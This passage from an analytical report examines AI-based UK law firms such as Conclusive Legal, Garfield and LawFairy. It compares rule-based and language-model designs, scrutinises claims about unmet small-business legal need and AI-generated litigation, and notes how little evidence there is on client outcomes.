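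For larger claims, the comparison should include what the client would owe after losing. Suppose the refrigeration company with the £60,000 claim bought six reviews at £595 each instead of Conclusive's £12,265 service. It would save £8,695. But if it lost, it would miss out on the £60,000 and owe the wholesaler £39,775, so almost £100,000 depends on the result. Full representation would have to raise its chance of winning by about nine percentage points to be worth the extra money. The threshold is probably lower in practice, because a represented winner can recover more in costs. Someone has to question the wholesaler's engineer during a three-day trial, and a director doing that for the first time could easily lower the company's chance of winning by more than nine points.

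Conclusive earns more when a client chooses full representation, so a client can fairly ask the solicitor what the extra work would change. Clients who are unsure can start with reviews and hand over the case later. The best time to hand it over is before the directions questionnaire, because a solicitor who takes over after that may be stuck with the timetable and experts the client asked for.

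## Other AI-based law firms and the clients they reach

Conclusive Legal lets a language model write the first draft and relies on a solicitor to find its mistakes. Garfield and LawFairy, two other SRA-authorised firms, give more control to rules that people wrote in advance. Each design suits some kinds of legal work much better than others.

### What decides in each design

Garfield recovers debts of up to £10,000. Its founder, Philip Young, told Thomas that it combines a deterministic expert system with a language model. The expert system applies written rules, such as "if the debtor has not replied by this date, offer the client a claim form", and always produces the same output from the same input. The language model builds text out of what is statistically likely, so it may word the same letter differently each time. The expert system has overall control, which Young says dramatically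 reduces hallucinations, and a lawyer still checks what the model helps to write.

This works well for an undisputed debt, because the steps and deadlines hardly vary between cases. The model is needed for little beyond tasks such as describing what the invoice was for. The design is weaker when the debtor has a real argument. If a café refuses to pay a £4,000 joinery bill because a counter has warped, for example, rules can be used to record the café's defence and calculate the next deadline, but not to determine whether the warping should reduce the bill by £200 or £2,000.

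LawFairy relies even less on its language model. The firm encodes immigration law into decision pathways, and generative AI supports the interface but does not decide any legal conclusion, according to *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026). LawFairy covers more than 70 immigration and nationality routes. An analysis costs £149, and users who want a lawyer can pay separately for one from a panel of 12 law firms and a few consultant solicitors.

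Eligibility rules suit this kind of software well. Suppose a rule bars applicants who have spent more than 180 days abroad in any 12 months. The software can check every 12-month period in a travel history accurately, while a language model or a tired solicitor might miscount. But if the rule has an exception for compelling personal reasons, counting days can't settle whether it covers an applicant who spent 200 days abroad because her father was dying.

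Sebastian Jenks, LawFairy's head of commercial, told Thomas that the system organises the evidence in cases like this and flags them for a person. His other examples included whether an applicant is credible and whether a refusal would interfere disproportionately with family life. The greater danger is a case that the system fails to flag. Sönke Lund of the International Bar Association warns that the encoded rules may not capture an exception or a discretion relevant to the facts. If the software doesn't collect the reason the applicant was abroad, it will classify her as ineligible and show every step that led to that result, and she will have little reason to doubt it.

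Conclusive's design handles varied disputes much better than LawFairy's. A model can read a folder of emails and draft a letter about almost any broken contract, even if no one has written rules for that kind of dispute. This lets a firm with three solicitors offer to handle debts, contracts and property. But a mistake can appear anywhere in a draft, so a solicitor has to check every draft. LawFairy can check a rule once and use it for thousands of clients until the law changes, which probably helps explain why its analysis costs about half as much as Conclusive's cheapest review.

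### The case against probabilistic AI

LawFairy's founder, Raj Panasar, is a former partner at the international firm Hogan Lovells. The *Law Society Gazette* reports his view that probabilistic AI is "fundamentally unsuitable" for regulated legal work, where "an outcome is either right or ...". He argues that an immigration decision must be right and that the adviser must be able to prove it. A language model's answer can sound equally confident whether or not it is right. The *Gazette* compares LawFairy's technology to the software in commercial flight simulators, where the same input must always give the same output and an auditor must be able to follow each step.

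Panasar is right about the value of an audit trail. If LawFairy gives someone a wrong answer, its staff can find the faulty rule, correct it and look for the other users it affected. When a language model makes a mistake, the firm using it may not be able to reproduce the mistake, let alone find out who else received a similar answer.

But if someone encodes a rule incorrectly in a deterministic system, or forgets to update it, every user in the same position gets the same wrong answer. The result also depends on what users tell the system. Neither Rose nor the *Gazette* reports whether LawFairy's interface only explains the questions or also turns users' own words into answers to them. If it does both, the language model could misread a user, and the system would then apply its rules to the wrong facts.

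The view that an outcome is either right or wrong also fits some legal work much better than the rest. Lund replies that laws are not always fully deterministic. In the refrigeration company's £60,000 claim, the judge has to decide how much warm air a loose seal let in and whether to believe the fitter. Two good solicitors could plead that claim differently without either being wrong.

Jenks accepts that some immigration cases need human judgement, so LawFairy's position is more moderate than Panasar's criticism suggests. Jenks and Panasar mainly disagree about how much legal work rules can handle. Jenks says they can handle "a large proportion" of immigration cases but gives no figure. The proportion is probably lower for disputes worth up to £100,000, but even there, interest, court fees and deadlines follow fixed rules. Conclusive would be wise to calculate these with ordinary software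 and use the language model only for the prose. It may already do so, but Fitzgerald has not said.

### One judgment and one visa

In June 2026 Garfield announced its first litigation victory, just over a year after it opened. The client was a freelancer whom a hospitality business had not paid for HR services. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *First litigation win for AI law firm* (2026), she used Garfield to write to the business and then issue a claim. When the business counterclaimed, she used Garfield to contest that too. Shortly before the trial, Garfield instructed a junior barrister, Dominic Li. Both sides had a barrister at the three-hour hearing at Wandsworth County Court, after which the judge awarded her £7,000 and dismissed the counterclaim.

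The case shows that a claim prepared with Garfield can succeed at trial against a proper defence, which no one could have known for certain from the firm's approval. It does not show how often that happens. A single win could occur even if Garfield's clients won only 5 percent of their trials, and a firm is more likely to publicise a win than a loss. Twenty wins in a row, with no cases left out, would be much better evidence, because the chance of such a run would be less than 5 percent if the win rate were below about 86 percent.

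Trials are also a small part of debt recovery, because many debtors pay after a letter or never file a defence. Garfield's success with those debtors matters more to most of its clients, so the amount clients collect for every £100 they are owed would be a more useful measure. The freelancer may also have gained less than £7,000. Winners of small claims can rarely recover a barrister's fee, and no one has reported what Li charged, who paid her fee or whether the business has paid the freelancer.

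LawFairy's first completed consumer case involved a Swiss national whom Rose calls "Tony". An immigration adviser had prepared his visa application under the wrong category. LawFairy's software identified the right one and explained why, and the same day the firm put him in touch with Jasmine Ashley-Tagoe, a consultant solicitor at the law firm Setfords. She found further unresolved issues and handled the corrected application, which was approved in September. LawFairy reported the case in November.

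The software apparently caught a serious mistake by a human adviser, and Ashley-Tagoe praised it for quickly finding the correct route and flagging points that needed judgement. She is not a neutral witness, because she got the work through LawFairy. The visa is weak evidence about the software, because she did so much of the work. Rose does not report whether the software had flagged the further issues Ashley-Tagoe found. If it had, the case shows the design working as intended, but if it missed them, Tony's corrected application might have failed without her.

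The case came after the firm's authorisation, but accounts differ on when the firm was authorised. Rose says 2025, while Thomas says February 2026. The later date is more likely, because the *Gazette* reported the authorisation as new in an article that included investment figures for all of 2025.

### Who else is entering the market

Conclusive launched during a busy few weeks for AI-native firms. Alecto, a conveyancing firm, announced £15 million of seed funding (Rose, 2026, *AI-native conveyancing firm raises £15m in seed funding*). Manifest OS, an American company that makes software for immigration lawyers, is preparing to open in London (Rose, 2026, *AI-native US firm opening in London as part of global expansion*). Lina Law has opened in Brussels and plans to open in France by the end of the year, according to Hilborne. Kyra Law, the unregulated firm that advises startups, says it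 has more than 150 clients.

| Firm | Kind of work | Funding | People | Regulation in England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusive Legal | Civil and commercial disputes | Private investors; amount not reported | Founder and two consultant solicitors | SRA |
| Alecto | Conveyancing | £15 million | 85 staff | Council for Licensed Conveyancers |
| Kyra Law | Commercial work, mainly for startups and growing companies | Self-funded | Three founders, three full-time solicitors and one part-time | None at present |
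| Manifest | Business immigration | $60 million in its 2026 round | First UK hire made; total not reported | Probably the Immigration Advice Authority |
| Lina Law | Business deals | €900,000 so far; seeking €5–10 million | Network of 35 lawyers who pay to use its software | Plans to apply for an ABS licence in 2027 |

None of the other four firms is reported to run court claims, so their growth is a poor guide to Conclusive's prospects. Kyra's co-founder Joey Irwin told Rose about a client that needed to raise £1.5 million by the end of the month. Other firms had quoted £30,000 and eight weeks, while Kyra quoted £10,000 and could meet the deadline. Irwin called these funding rounds relatively routine. Both sides normally want the deal to go through, whereas in litigation the opposing lawyer looks for mistakes in the documents and will use any that help.

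Alecto says it reached £6 million in annualised revenue within eight months of trading. This figure scales up revenue from a shorter period to a full year, so it is not the amount the firm has earned. It works out at £500,000 a month, but Rose found that Alecto made only 23 applications about registered land in October, compared with 10,396 by ONP Solicitors. If those 23 cases produced all of the revenue, each would have brought in more than £21,000, far more than an ordinary conveyancing fee. The gap may have an innocent explanation, because the application figures leave out unfinished work and much of the work for sellers. Buyers' lawyers apply to the Land Registry only after a purchase completes.

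Alecto had three staff in January and now has 85, so its model still seems to need a lot of people. Its claimed revenue works out at about £71,000 per member of staff. Kyra's, at just over £1 million a year, works out at roughly £150,000 for each founder and full-time equivalent solicitor. Alecto may have hired early for work it expects in 2027, when it wants to become the UK's leading provider of property legal services. Even so, a firm that copies Conclusive may still need to hire in order to grow, despite using AI.

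### Where "three issues a year" comes from

AI-based firms often say they serve people who would otherwise have no lawyer. Conclusive's evidence for this is unnamed "government research", which Dino repeats. The research gives an average of three legal issues a year, with professional advice in 25 percent of cases.

The 25 percent matches a figure in the Legal Services Board's *Small business legal needs*, a survey of businesses with fewer than 50 employees in England and Wales. The fieldwork ran from July to September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, so the survey cannot show how many businesses now ask a chatbot instead of a professional. A firm could easily describe the Board's work as government research, although the Board is not a government department.

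According to Legal Futures' *LSB urges Citizens Advice-style service for small businesses*, 10,228 owners and managers took part. The Legal Services Board's *Research Specification* (2021) describes an online questionnaire that asked about 84 kinds of legal problem over the previous 12 months, then picked one problem at random for detailed questions, including where the business had looked for help. Random selection is useful because people left to choose would probably talk about their worst dispute. But the 25 percent therefore describes one problem per business, so a firm with 20 problems counts no more than a firm with one. The Board suggested weighting the answers by sector and number of employees, as in earlier surveys.

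The figure of three issues probably comes from the researchers' estimate that 1.8 million small businesses had 15.4 million legal issues between them. Dividing 15.4 million by all 5.46 million businesses in England and Wales gives 2.8 each, which rounds to three. No one has confirmed that the figure was calculated this way.

Dino may also have been describing a YouGov survey. Crunch's *Failing to take care of legal issues costing UK SMEs £13.6 billion* reports that companies with fewer than ten employees averaged three legal issues a year. London Loves Business' *YouGov Survey shows UK SMEs encounter eight legal issues a year* (2017) gives an average of eight for all small and medium-sized businesses. Neither article describes the survey as government research, so the Board's survey fits Dino's description better.

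If the figure does come from the Board's survey, it misrepresents the typical business. Only 32 percent of small businesses had any legal issue that year, and those that did had between eight and nine each. A firm looking for clients should therefore expect frequent problems at a minority of businesses rather than three at every business.

### How much of the need is unmet

Not all of the other 75 percent needed a solicitor. The Legal Services Board counts a legal need only where a business would benefit from professional support. On that basis, it estimated that 12 percent of businesses with a legal issue had an unmet need and 3 percent had a need that was met, so four out of five businesses that needed help did not get enough of it. The 12 percent amounts to about 216,000 of the 1.8 million businesses with a legal issue, far fewer than the 1.35 million in the other 75 percent. The researchers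 called their modelling experimental, so the true number could be quite different.

The 25 percent also includes help from people who are not lawyers. Accountants were the main source of advice more often than solicitors, and only 24 percent of businesses seeking professional help used a regulated legal provider. Together, these figures suggest that about 6 percent of businesses with a legal issue used one. Some of the rest had tax problems, which an accountant may handle better, and most did not need a litigation firm.

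Decent evidence supports Fitzgerald's claim that price puts businesses off. The Legal Services Board's *New research reveals the legal struggles facing small businesses* reports that only 10 percent of those surveyed thought lawyers were cost-effective, and that almost one in five of those who paid for legal services used personal savings. Legal Futures' *LSB: SMEs attracted by firms with price transparency* describes an earlier analysis of the Board's data, in which small businesses were twice as likely to seek a lawyer's advice if they trusted lawyers to be open about fees. Publishing prices may help Conclusive, though the link may also exist because businesses that already use lawyers trust them more.

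Conclusive's combination of software and a solicitor also matches what some businesses have asked for. The Legal Services Board's *Lawtech and SMEs* (2021) reports interviews with 40 small and medium-sized businesses. Of the 30 that had never used legal technology, 23 were interested in trying it, and access to human lawyers would have encouraged them further. However, businesses that express interest in an interview may not be willing to pay £595 for a review.

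Still, a large unmet need does not prove that AI-based firms are meeting it, and most of their known clients could already get professional help. Tony had already paid an immigration adviser, Kyra's fundraising client had quotes from other law firms, most people who buy a home use a conveyancer anyway, and Manifest's clients are employers moving staff between countries. Garfield's freelancer is the best example of a client who might otherwise have gone without help, because a £7,000 debt is often too small to justify a traditional solicitor's bill. These firms may still offer the others a cheaper or better service. Conclusive has yet to report on any of its clients.

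### Could cheap drafting flood the courts?

If AI makes good claims cheaper to bring, it does the same for bad ones. Robert Buckland, a former lord chancellor (the minister responsible for the courts), raised this problem at a conference in September 2026. *UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation* (So, 2026) reports his argument that the cost of paying a lawyer used to limit long, weak submissions. A litigant without a lawyer can now turn a grievance into particulars, witness statements and a skeleton argument at almost no cost, but the other side has to pay someone to read them.

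Buckland wants judges to replace that limit with costs orders. He sees no need for special AI rules, because Part 44 of the Civil Procedure Rules already lets judges take unreasonable conduct into account. At the start of a case, the court would tell the parties that they may use AI but must check the facts and authorities and keep documents to a proportionate length. It would also warn them that they might have to pay for unreasonable expense caused by AI.

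Making losers pay could deter weak claims better than expensive drafting does. Suppose one person has a 10 percent chance of winning £5,000 and another has a 90 percent chance of winning £700. Ignoring court fees, the weak claim is worth £500 on average and the strong one £630. If each person had to buy a £795 letter from Conclusive, both would lose money on average, while a free chatbot would make both claims worth bringing. If every loser then had to pay £1,000, the weak claim would lose £400 on average, but the strong one would still be worth £530.

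Real costs orders are much less precise, because judges would make them only for unreasonable conduct, and losing is not unreasonable in itself. If only half of the people who lost such weak claims had to pay the £1,000, the average penalty would fall to £450 and the weak claim would be worth bringing again. The threat also does not deter someone whose chatbot has convinced them that they will win. And it could frighten off a person with a good claim and no savings, the kind of client these firms say they want to help.

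Buckland recognises part of this problem. He would treat someone who honestly believes a false statement from an AI tool differently from someone who keeps relying on a case after learning it does not exist. He also warned against disparaging litigants in person, since many cannot afford a lawyer. So does not report any figures from him on how many extra claims AI has caused or how many of them were weak. A rise in the total would not show how many were weak, because some of the new claims would be good ones that people used to abandon.

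Conclusive could make the problem better or worse. A solicitor who tells a caller to drop a hopeless claim saves time for everyone, including the court. But a client can also pay to have a hopeless claim tidied up, which makes it harder for the other side to dismiss quickly. The firm could show which is more common by publishing the share of callers it advises not to sue.

### The missing evidence on outcomes

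There is very little research on whether legal AI leaves people better off. Holli Sargeant of Cambridge University reviewed the evidence on AI in administrative, civil and family justice for the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research. Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, reports that only seven of the 45 tools Sargeant focused on had any public evaluation data. Developers and users had measured things like processing time, but not whether people understood what was happening to them or got a fair result. Many performance claims were self-reported and had no published method, as with Conclusive's test on 152 planted issues.

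Sargeant also analysed more than 3,800 queries from over 1,000 people to a legal tool running on GPT-4. About 70 percent gave no facts about the person's situation, so even a good lawyer could not have answered them properly. A newer model might prompt users for the missing facts, but it would have to identify which ones matter. To get these facts, LawFairy asks set questions and Conclusive starts its reviews with a call. The call lets a solicitor follow up unexpected answers, but it lasts only 15 minutes.

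Conclusive could start collecting better evidence with its first clients. It could ask each of them at the start whether, without the firm, they would have hired another solicitor, used a chatbot or given up. A year later it could ask how much money they had received or saved after paying all their costs. It would have to include clients who dropped their claims or lost, because those who won will be the easiest to find and the most willing to reply.
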